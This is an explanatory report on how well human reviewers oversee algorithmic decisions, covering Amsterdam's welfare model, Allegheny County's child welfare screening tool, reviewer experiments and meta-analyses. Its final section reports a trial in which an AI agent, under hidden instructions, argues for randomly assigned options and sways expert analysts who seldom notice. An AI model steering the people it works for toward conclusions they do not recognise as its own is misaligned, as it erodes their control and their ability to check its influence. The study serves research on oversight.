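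The power to refuse a system has moved to a higher level of the city government. In its October 2023 reply to the audit office, the executive promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval, and that it would discuss with councillors how far the city can exclude bias.

Bodaar told the reporters in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city does use AI elsewhere. Since July 2025, a tool described in the Algorithm Register entry *Discharge advice tool* has picked out requests from low-income residents that qualify for tax relief, and an employee makes the final decision. De Zwart had suggested going further and looking for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

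The caseworkers' own bias has received less attention. The city promised a report on it but had postponed the report several times by June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, an unfinished 2024 draft of a letter to councillors, lists the existing protections: a second person checks each decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city doesn't ask applicants about religion or origin. None of these would reveal a bias that shows up only in the totals, such as the one against women.

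## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to screen reports about children since August 2016. The tool gives each report a risk score, and staff at the county's child welfare office decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. The county has let outside researchers analyse its data and watch its staff at work. This makes it one of the best-documented cases of human reviewers improving on a system's output, although researchers still disagree about whether the staff improved on the tool or the tool improved on the staff. Some of the figures also changed when the county corrected its data.

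An unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family and may end with a court removing a child, while a report that staff wrongly set aside may leave a child in danger. These decisions disproportionately affect Black children. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child.

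### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate reports that allege abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate the others, which mostly concern neglect and make up about four-fifths of the total, so the tool can affect only those. A call screener takes the report, checks the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate the report ("screen it in"), and a supervisor then decides.

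De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, arrived at a score:

1. One model estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care after an investigation. A second model estimated how likely it was that someone would report the child again.
2. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering about a twentieth of cases.
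3. The screener saw a single number, which was the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

If a girl scored 6 on one model and 16 on the other, and her brother scored 11 and 4, the screener saw 16. The models drew on administrative records, including earlier reports, criminal justice history, behavioural health treatment and public benefits, but not on what the caller had just said.

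A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a supervisor could still decide against an investigation if she documented her reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decided against investigating 34% of the reports with this label. A later study that counted children rather than reports and used corrected scores put the figure at 21%.

The current version of the tool predicts only whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and investigation is the default. In 2018, the county added a "Low Risk Protocol", which recommends against investigating some low-scoring families with no young children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating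 a high-risk family, but they don't need it to investigate a low-risk one. Screeners can therefore override the tool more easily to start an investigation than to prevent one.

Most reports pass through what Baum and Laux call a gate, where nothing happens until a supervisor decides. Reports that score above the threshold go through something closer to what they call a switch. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence the later decision about removing a child.

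### What the county did before launch

The tool came out of a two-year process that began with a call for proposals in 2014, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services report *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The county chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Two outside academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, wrote an ethical analysis, to which the county published a reply. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. That argument depends on how accuracy is measured, which was later disputed.

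The effects of the public's involvement are harder to identify. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists community engagement among the steps before launch but doesn't name a design choice that resulted from it. Some changes made after the launch are easier to trace. The designers acknowledged problems with predicting new reports and dropped that model in 2018. The second version also stopped using public benefits records.

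The county also commissioned outside evaluations and published the results, even when they were mixed. The first impact evaluation, by two Stanford researchers in 2019, found that the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. It also found a smaller racial gap in investigations and possibly a larger one in accuracy.

### When the scores were wrong

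For about the first year and a half, some of the scores screeners saw were wrong because database queries returned zeros for families that had a history, and these errors fed into the models. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. Deliberately showing screeners wrong scores for real families would have been unethical, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how trained staff respond to bad scores.

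The researchers compared decisions from before the launch with decisions made between August 2016 and December 2017. They excluded reports where staff had no choice, which left 11,802. They then recalculated what the score should have been and compared it with the one staff saw on the screen.

Screeners took some account of the tool. They still investigated around 45% of reports overall, but they investigated more of the high-scoring families and fewer of the low-scoring ones. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

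Staff didn't follow the tool blindly either. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. The difference was clearest in the middle of the scale, among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Staff investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Since investigators don't see the score, this is fairly good evidence that the screeners had been right to worry.

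Screeners were much less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated these families about as often as families whose displayed score was correct. Even with the mandatory label, the 57% investigation rate is well above the average for all reports. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, and others may have received one because of the label.

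A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. The results therefore show that screeners could partly make up for a broken model, but provide little evidence about whether they judge families better than a working one. Screeners could do this without realising that anything was wrong, because they had formed their own view of the family and often trusted it over a faulty score that conflicted with it.

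This protected individual children, but the fault lasted well over a year. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. But they add that screeners might then have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions up to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone and every child with a score of 15 or more, the range it labelled "high risk", was investigated. That policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

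In April 2022 the county sent the researchers a better dataset and told them that the old one contained errors, such as several identities for the same child. The *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the new data. The last row of the table uses its figures for a stricter hypothetical policy, which investigates only children with the mandatory label.

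| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, corrected data | Gap, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points | 14.4 points |

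The main result held up, since the tool alone would still have produced a much larger gap than the staff did. But the comparison is less even than it first looked. Cheng and colleagues had chosen 15 as the cut-off partly because the tool would then investigate about as many children as the staff did. In the corrected data, it would have investigated 59% of Black and white children, against 47% for the staff. That difference may account for some of the extra gap, but probably not all of it, because the stricter policy would have investigated far fewer children than the staff did and still produced a larger gap.

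The tool was right more often than the staff by 4.5 points in the original data, but the staff were ahead by 2 points in the corrected data, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. Both figures are doubtful because they count a decision to investigate as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone reported the child again soon afterwards. The investigation itself can affect both outcomes.

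A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily fairer, because children in one group may face more danger at home. The study can't show how much of the gap that staff removed was unjustified.

### Who corrected whom

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-alone comparison as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the tool without people. They used nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare staff with and without the tool. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 percentage points, or 31%. It also cut the gap in removals from home by about half, though this estimate is only weakly significant when reports of abuse serve as a control group.

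The two studies can both be right, although one credits staff with correcting the tool and the other credits the tool with correcting staff. Black children receive high scores more often, so following the score alone would produce a large racial gap in investigation rates, even though families with equal scores would be treated equally. Staff working without the tool produced a smaller overall gap, but they investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score, by 6.4 percentage points. The tool roughly halved that same-score difference, while staff discretion kept the overall gap smaller than the score alone would have made it.

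The effect on the overall gap is less certain than these percentages suggest. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap barely changed when the county introduced the tool, although they covered a shorter period and counted children instead of reports. Even in Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly figures, the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, except among the highest-scoring reports. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

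Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarizes a second Stanford study, reports "striking alignment" between the evaluations. It also reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but its table marks neither result as statistically significant. The study period also extended into the COVID-19 pandemic.

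*Better Together* (2025) reports the study with the best design, a field experiment in a Colorado county that randomly assigned whether staff could see the score from a similar tool. Access to the score reduced racial gaps in investigations among low-risk children. However, Black children made up only about 4% of the children in that county's system. The score also came without Allegheny's default, so the experiment is mostly evidence about the effect of the score alone.

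### Why the screeners could help

Reviewers in laboratory experiments often do much worse than this, so the conditions in Allegheny matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues could only suggest explanations, because they studied past decisions and couldn't vary those conditions.

The most convincing explanation is that the screeners had information the model lacked. They had heard the allegation, and they could look up the family's records directly, including the history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. When Cheng and colleagues visited the office in July 2021, they watched a screener handle a case with a score of 20, the maximum. The family had a long record with the county, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Another screener recommended investigating a family with a score of only 11, because the report combined alleged drug use,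 young children, earlier truancy and serious dental problems. She said one or two of these wouldn't have been enough.

The staff could also act on what they knew, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms they had causal power as well as epistemic access. The supervisors' record of overriding the mandatory label shows that this power was real.

The supervisors also had some time for each decision. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) describe watching two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. That is not long, but a screener had already assembled each file, and colleagues discussed difficult reports across their desks. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the screeners, however, may not have time to go through all of a family's records.

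The order of work may also have helped. Cheng and colleagues report that screeners made their recommendation before running the tool, as the EDPS advises. But Kawakami and colleagues, who apparently made the same visits, describe the score as one of the inputs to the recommendation. If practice varied, this safeguard depended on each screener's habits.

The screeners who coped with the faulty scores had learned the job without any score. Anyone who has joined the office since August 2016 has always worked with one, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newcomers would do as well.

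### Objections from staff and families

Kawakami and colleagues found that after five years the tool was still a source of tension for the screeners and supervisors who corrected it, and many saw it as a missed opportunity. Organisational pressures and incentives helped shape how much they relied on it. One supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that staff used "real... information to make the decision and not numbers". But supervisors can reject screeners' recommendations, and one screener said "I have very limited power".

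Many also thought the tool predicted the wrong thing. They were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs, while the tool predicted outcomes two years ahead. Some objected that new reports are a poor sign of abuse, because separated parents report each other out of spite. One pointed out that an investigation itself raises the chance of removal, since only the county's child welfare office can remove a child.

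Staff and evaluators see the default differently. Cheng and colleagues warned that the mandatory label could discourage useful disagreement. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the same default with much of the improvement in racial equity, because it restrains screeners who would otherwise treat similar families differently. Among the highest-scoring reports, the racial gap in investigations fell by 6 percentage points, or 65%. Staff also missed fewer children in that group who later entered foster care, but they carried out more investigations that were not followed by a foster care placement. Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how the extra investigations helped or harmed the families. Rittenhouse and colleagues are now studying how investigation affects children near the threshold.

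For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system. Most opposed predictive risk models, which they thought made existing problems worse. Participants suggested using data to evaluate agencies and their staff, to tell teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family, or to direct help to families before anything went wrong. Some preferred solutions with little or no technology.

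The participants came mostly from New York and California, and an organisation for affected parents helped recruit about a third of them, so the workshops don't measure opinion in Allegheny County. They do show what issues people raise when researchers ask whether a tool should exist. Earlier workshops, which other researchers ran with a child welfare agency, covered specific design choices. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers went further and blocked an algorithm for predicting which children might enter the juvenile justice system.

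Allegheny County has told critics that the tool supports professional judgement and doesn't replace it, which fits the evidence on overrides. The county answered the charge that the first version penalised poverty by saying that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. A supervisor countered that other records, such as those from public mental health services, could still raise poor families' scores. The county also argued that it might be unethical *not* to use the tool, given its accuracy, but that argument looks weaker now that the comparison between the tool and staff has been shown to depend so heavily on the data.

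These replies mostly concern how well the tool works, and they don't give families a way to refuse it. The county still uses the tool and advises other places that are considering their own. Oregon stopped using an algorithm in child welfare, and California abandoned plans for one, in both cases partly over concerns about racial equity.

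## Experiments on reviewers facing a faulty or biased system

The Allegheny screeners caught some of the tool's bad scores, but a reviewer can also overturn outputs that were right. Whether she lowers the error rate depends on the share of outputs the system gets wrong (p), the share of those errors she corrects (d), and the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides (f). The final error rate is the errors she misses plus the errors she adds:

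p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the lender's model gets 5% of applications wrong, and its reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct decisions. Out of 10,000 applications, the model gets 500 wrong. She corrects 200 of these but wrongly overrides 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions. That leaves 585 errors, a rate of 5.85%, so the lender would have made fewer mistakes without her. If she wrongly overrides only 1% of the correct decisions, the rate falls to 3.95%.

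Review reduces errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − p)/p, where d is the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong decision, f is her chance of overturning a right one, and p is the model's error rate. The ratio d/f must exceed 4 at an error rate of 20%, 19 at 5%, and 99 at 1%. A reviewer who reduces errors with a mediocre model can therefore add errors when the lender buys a better one, even if she works just as carefully.

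The formula counts every error equally. A hospital might accept several false alarms to avoid missing one heart defect, so a reviewer who raises the total error rate could still be worth having.

Organisations rarely know d or f. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) recommends estimating d by planting known errors, as airports do with fictional weapons. The lender would also need to include decisions it knows are correct, or a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

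### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, tested what happens when a system that people have reason to trust malfunctions. In this randomised study, 48 participants (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students) listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations.

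The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations so that they were right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI they were checking. To score that low, they must have rejected almost 10% of its correct answers, or more if they caught any of its errors. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants working without it.

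After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although by then every recommendation was wrong.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This order, which the EDPS recommends, is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think about a case before they can accept a machine's answer. It didn't improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

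The accuracy of the group's initial answers hardly changed between blocks, so in the last block these participants often abandoned correct initial answers. Their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. A reviewer who judges first sees every disagreement, but that only helps if she considers that the system might be wrong.

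*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians diagnosing cases with a customised chatbot, also found no significant difference between consulting the AI first and consulting it second. The order of work therefore seems to be a weak safeguard by itself. Recording the clinician's first answer is still useful to an auditor, since it shows how often clinicians abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. It may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

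The heart-sound study was a laboratory test of one narrow skill. The participants couldn't examine a patient, and the blocks always came in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. Real malfunctions may also be subtler or intermittent, and so harder to spot. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also monitor results across many patients.

### Fair and discriminatory recommendations

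The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. This is evidently the hiring and lending research that the EDPS cites. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the design:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.
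2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out both.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between two applicants, twelve times each. They saw six facts about each applicant, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

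The researchers randomly gave the professionals recommendations from a fair model, a generic model, or neither. They also told those who received recommendations whether their model could lead them to discriminate. The professionals relied on the model to the same extent whatever they were told. Even when the model strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

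The generic model still passed on its bias. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into a preference for men. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the reversal was stronger among male professionals. The generic model also made people less likely to choose Italians, and the fair model did not reduce the German professionals' existing bias against them.

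The professionals gained no accuracy in return. With the generic model, the borrowers they chose repaid an average of 110 units on a loan of 100, about the same as without any AI. Following every recommendation would have raised the average to 120. The models' advantage may be inflated, though, because they had been trained on data from the same applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. These professionals often overrode the recommendations, but they did so about as often when the advice was fair as when it was discriminatory, so frequent overrides should not be taken as a sign of good oversight.

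Asking the reviewers about the AI wouldn't have revealed the problem. Those with the generic model rated it as no less fair than the others rated the fair model. How much people said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also wanted to learn how their decisions turned out, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. Many thought they could judge an individual's situation better than a model could, and doubted that an AI could rate an interview.

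The experiment gave the professionals little chance to show it, because they had no more information about the applicants than the generic model did. The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, had heard the caller and could look up the family's history. An employer whose recruiters meet the candidates might therefore get better results. But a recruiter who knows more can still prefer candidates like herself, and the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

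The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, calls for a shift from individual reviewers to a wider system of oversight. Organisations would monitor the outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together and give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### The average across hundreds of experiments

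*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare studies with different scales, it used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

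Combining people with the AI gave better results than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). This is consistent with the formula, since a more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. To improve on that accuracy, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one. People did this with birds, which they classified well on their own, but not with hotel reviews, where their own accuracy was little better than chance.

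These experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated version of their analysis, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI as of October 2026. It reports the same pattern, in which people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The human checks of the agents' work were also small.

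The two analyses differ on explanations, which made no significant difference in the 2024 data. In the newer data, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. A good explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2026 dermatology study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced their accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians didn't show this pattern.

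Both meta-analyses average performance over whole sets of tasks, so they don't directly test human oversight as a safeguard, which may be meant to prevent a rare disaster. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the AI can't be used alone, so the gain over unaided people matters more. But a company that adds a reviewer to make an accurate system safer can't assume the reviewer will help.

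### Where review helped

A recent example of useful review comes from debt collection. If a person being sued doesn't respond, a US court can grant the creditor a default judgment after checking that the paperwork meets legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, attorneys have about four minutes for each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

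Working with the court, they built an assistant that checks each requirement as follows:

1. It finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations or tables.
2. It locates each extract in the original documents and discards any it can't find.
3. It writes a recommendation that cites the remaining extracts, which the user can view in the case file.

The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, for up to ten minutes each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided. They beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by 1 to 3 points, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

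The citations probably helped because checking a date on a particular page is quicker than searching a 55-page file for it. The students and the assistant may also have made different mistakes, so each could correct the other. The court's own staff have more experience but less time, and the researchers haven't yet tested the assistant with them.

Making a system's work easier to check doesn't always make people check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays for people who verify the work of AI agents. A new design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

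*Better Together* reports a child protection trial in Colorado in which giving staff access to a risk score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although staff investigated about as many families as before. Staff reviewed reports in teams of about five and didn't simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it didn't cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The study also estimates that staff with the score made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, but this comparison is simulated because the county couldn't legally or practically let the algorithm decide.

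In several medical trials, AI helped clinicians, but they still did worse than the AI. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used difficult kidney cases and also summarises the results of *From Tool to Teammate*. The table compares these two trials with one requirement from the court study and the two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues cite.

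| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Checking a debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| General diagnosis | 75% | 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Kidney diagnosis (correct answer among the top three) | 37% | 77% | 58% |

In the kidney trial, the clinicians did well with the AI's suggestions and rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing them. But if a hospital had used these clinicians to check the model, the error rate would have risen from 23% to over 42%. The trial can therefore be used to argue for giving doctors an AI assistant, but also against relying on doctors as the safeguard for an AI.

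### Trust in the human touch

People are more willing to accept an AI system if a person is involved. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence for this but limited evidence that oversight reduces risk. The studies it reviews cover people affected by AI decisions and members of the public who imagine AI in high-risk settings.

People give sensible reasons for wanting a human involved. They expect a human to prevent bad outcomes, consider their individual circumstances and show empathy. Some think a person would be easier to persuade, could explain the decision or would be accountable if it went wrong. A doctor with enough knowledge and authority can provide some of these benefits even if she doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate. But In-Mind notes that a purely symbolic human role can also make AI feel more familiar.

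Patients can see that a doctor is involved but not how many errors she catches or causes, so a hospital could win their trust with a review that doesn't help them. If the doctor can't explain the system's answer or isn't allowed to change it, patients are relying on protections they don't have.

Such trust can also increase the number of people a faulty system harms. Suppose the lender's reviewer reassures customers enough that the lender can increase its automated lending from 10,000 to 20,000 applications a year. If she corrects 40% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions, the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 1,170. Rejected applicants who believe a person has already checked their case may also be less likely to appeal, and the lender would lose another chance to find its mistakes.

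## A trial of analysts who made judgement calls with an AI agent

The researchers who tested doctors on heart sounds could count mistakes because they knew which recordings were abnormal. The choice of a safeguard rarely has a known right answer. When the lender finds its skewed rejection rate, it may have equally good reasons to retrain the model or to use it only for small loans. If the lender's risk committee asks an AI system for advice, an outsider can't count the errors that the advice causes or prevents. She can only measure its influence, meaning how often the committee would have decided differently if the AI had argued for something else.

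*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of analysts who made judgement calls with an AI agent, carried out for Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI still makes the decisions that matter. The participants analysed a farming programme rather than an AI system, but like people choosing safeguards, they had several defensible options and no answer key. Safeguard decisions also often depend on this sort of analysis. In Amsterdam, the choice of fairness measure determined whether the first fraud model looked harsher on Dutch applicants or on everyone else.

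### A coin flip behind each piece of advice

The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing caused another. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that can carry out tasks with many steps. In this trial, it did so by writing and running code.

Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or close it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board never said what it meant by productivity. The analyst had to choose a definition and settle three other questions before making a recommendation.

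For each analyst's decisions, the researchers flipped a virtual coin to choose which of two options the agent would favour each time. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the strongest case the data would support. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip determined which side it took on the final recommendation.

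The coin flips separate influence from independent agreement. An analyst and an agent may agree simply because the same good reasons led both to that choice. But a coin flip isn't based on reasons, so without any influence the analyst's choice would match it about half the time.

The Chinese news site ifeng, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), gives the share of analysts who chose the agent's side on each of the four analytical decisions:

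| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give larger producers more weight | 90% |
| Comparison | Compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Coverage | Farms that joined the service, or the whole membership | 81% |

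### What the agent changed

Overall, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

The 72% and 86% figures are consistent if no analyst deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested. In 72% of decisions, the analyst would have followed the agent whichever way it argued. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin matched that choice half the time. This accidental agreement adds 14 percentage points to the 72, for a total of 86% agreement.

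The agent often changed the minds of analysts who had already formed an opinion. In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. When the agent then argued for the other side, analysts switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. One analyst had spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two of the decisions in the plan, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The 60% is a rough figure because only about half of the 38 cases were disagreements, but the difference is far too large to put down to chance.

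The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured closure. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). By that stage analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for judgement.

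However, the earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the result. Each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to take it across the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The 82% might be lower with a new group of analysts, but a committee can clearly keep the final vote and still lose control of the result, just as stakeholders can when someone else decides which models they can choose from.

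### Reasons that came from the agent

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen one option over the other. The analysts couldn't look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

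The analysts' confidence didn't reveal the agent's influence either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it), analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin flips.

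People misjudged what influenced their decisions long before AI agents existed. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued homes after seeing false listing prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

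The low rate of acknowledgement in the Anthropic trial is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because the question was about reasons. Someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as her reason without saying where she heard it. The analysts also remembered most of their choices correctly. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

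The distinction hardly matters to an auditor, because the written justification would look the same in both cases. Uber lost its court case in Amsterdam partly because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done. A company whose reviewers work with an AI agent could produce a well-argued note for every decision without showing that the reviewers had made up their own minds.

### Were the analysts wrong to go along?

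Researchers normally call reliance on AI appropriate if people accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't apply here, because both options were defensible. Following the agent didn't make an analyst's work less accurate. The analysts were also new to farming, so they may have had no strong view about how to measure a farm's productivity. The agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions.

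Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, compared the result to classic subconscious manipulation, according to ifeng. That comparison seems too strong, because the agent argued honestly and the analysts could read every word. They didn't know that the researchers had assigned the agent's opinions, but that didn't make its arguments any worse.

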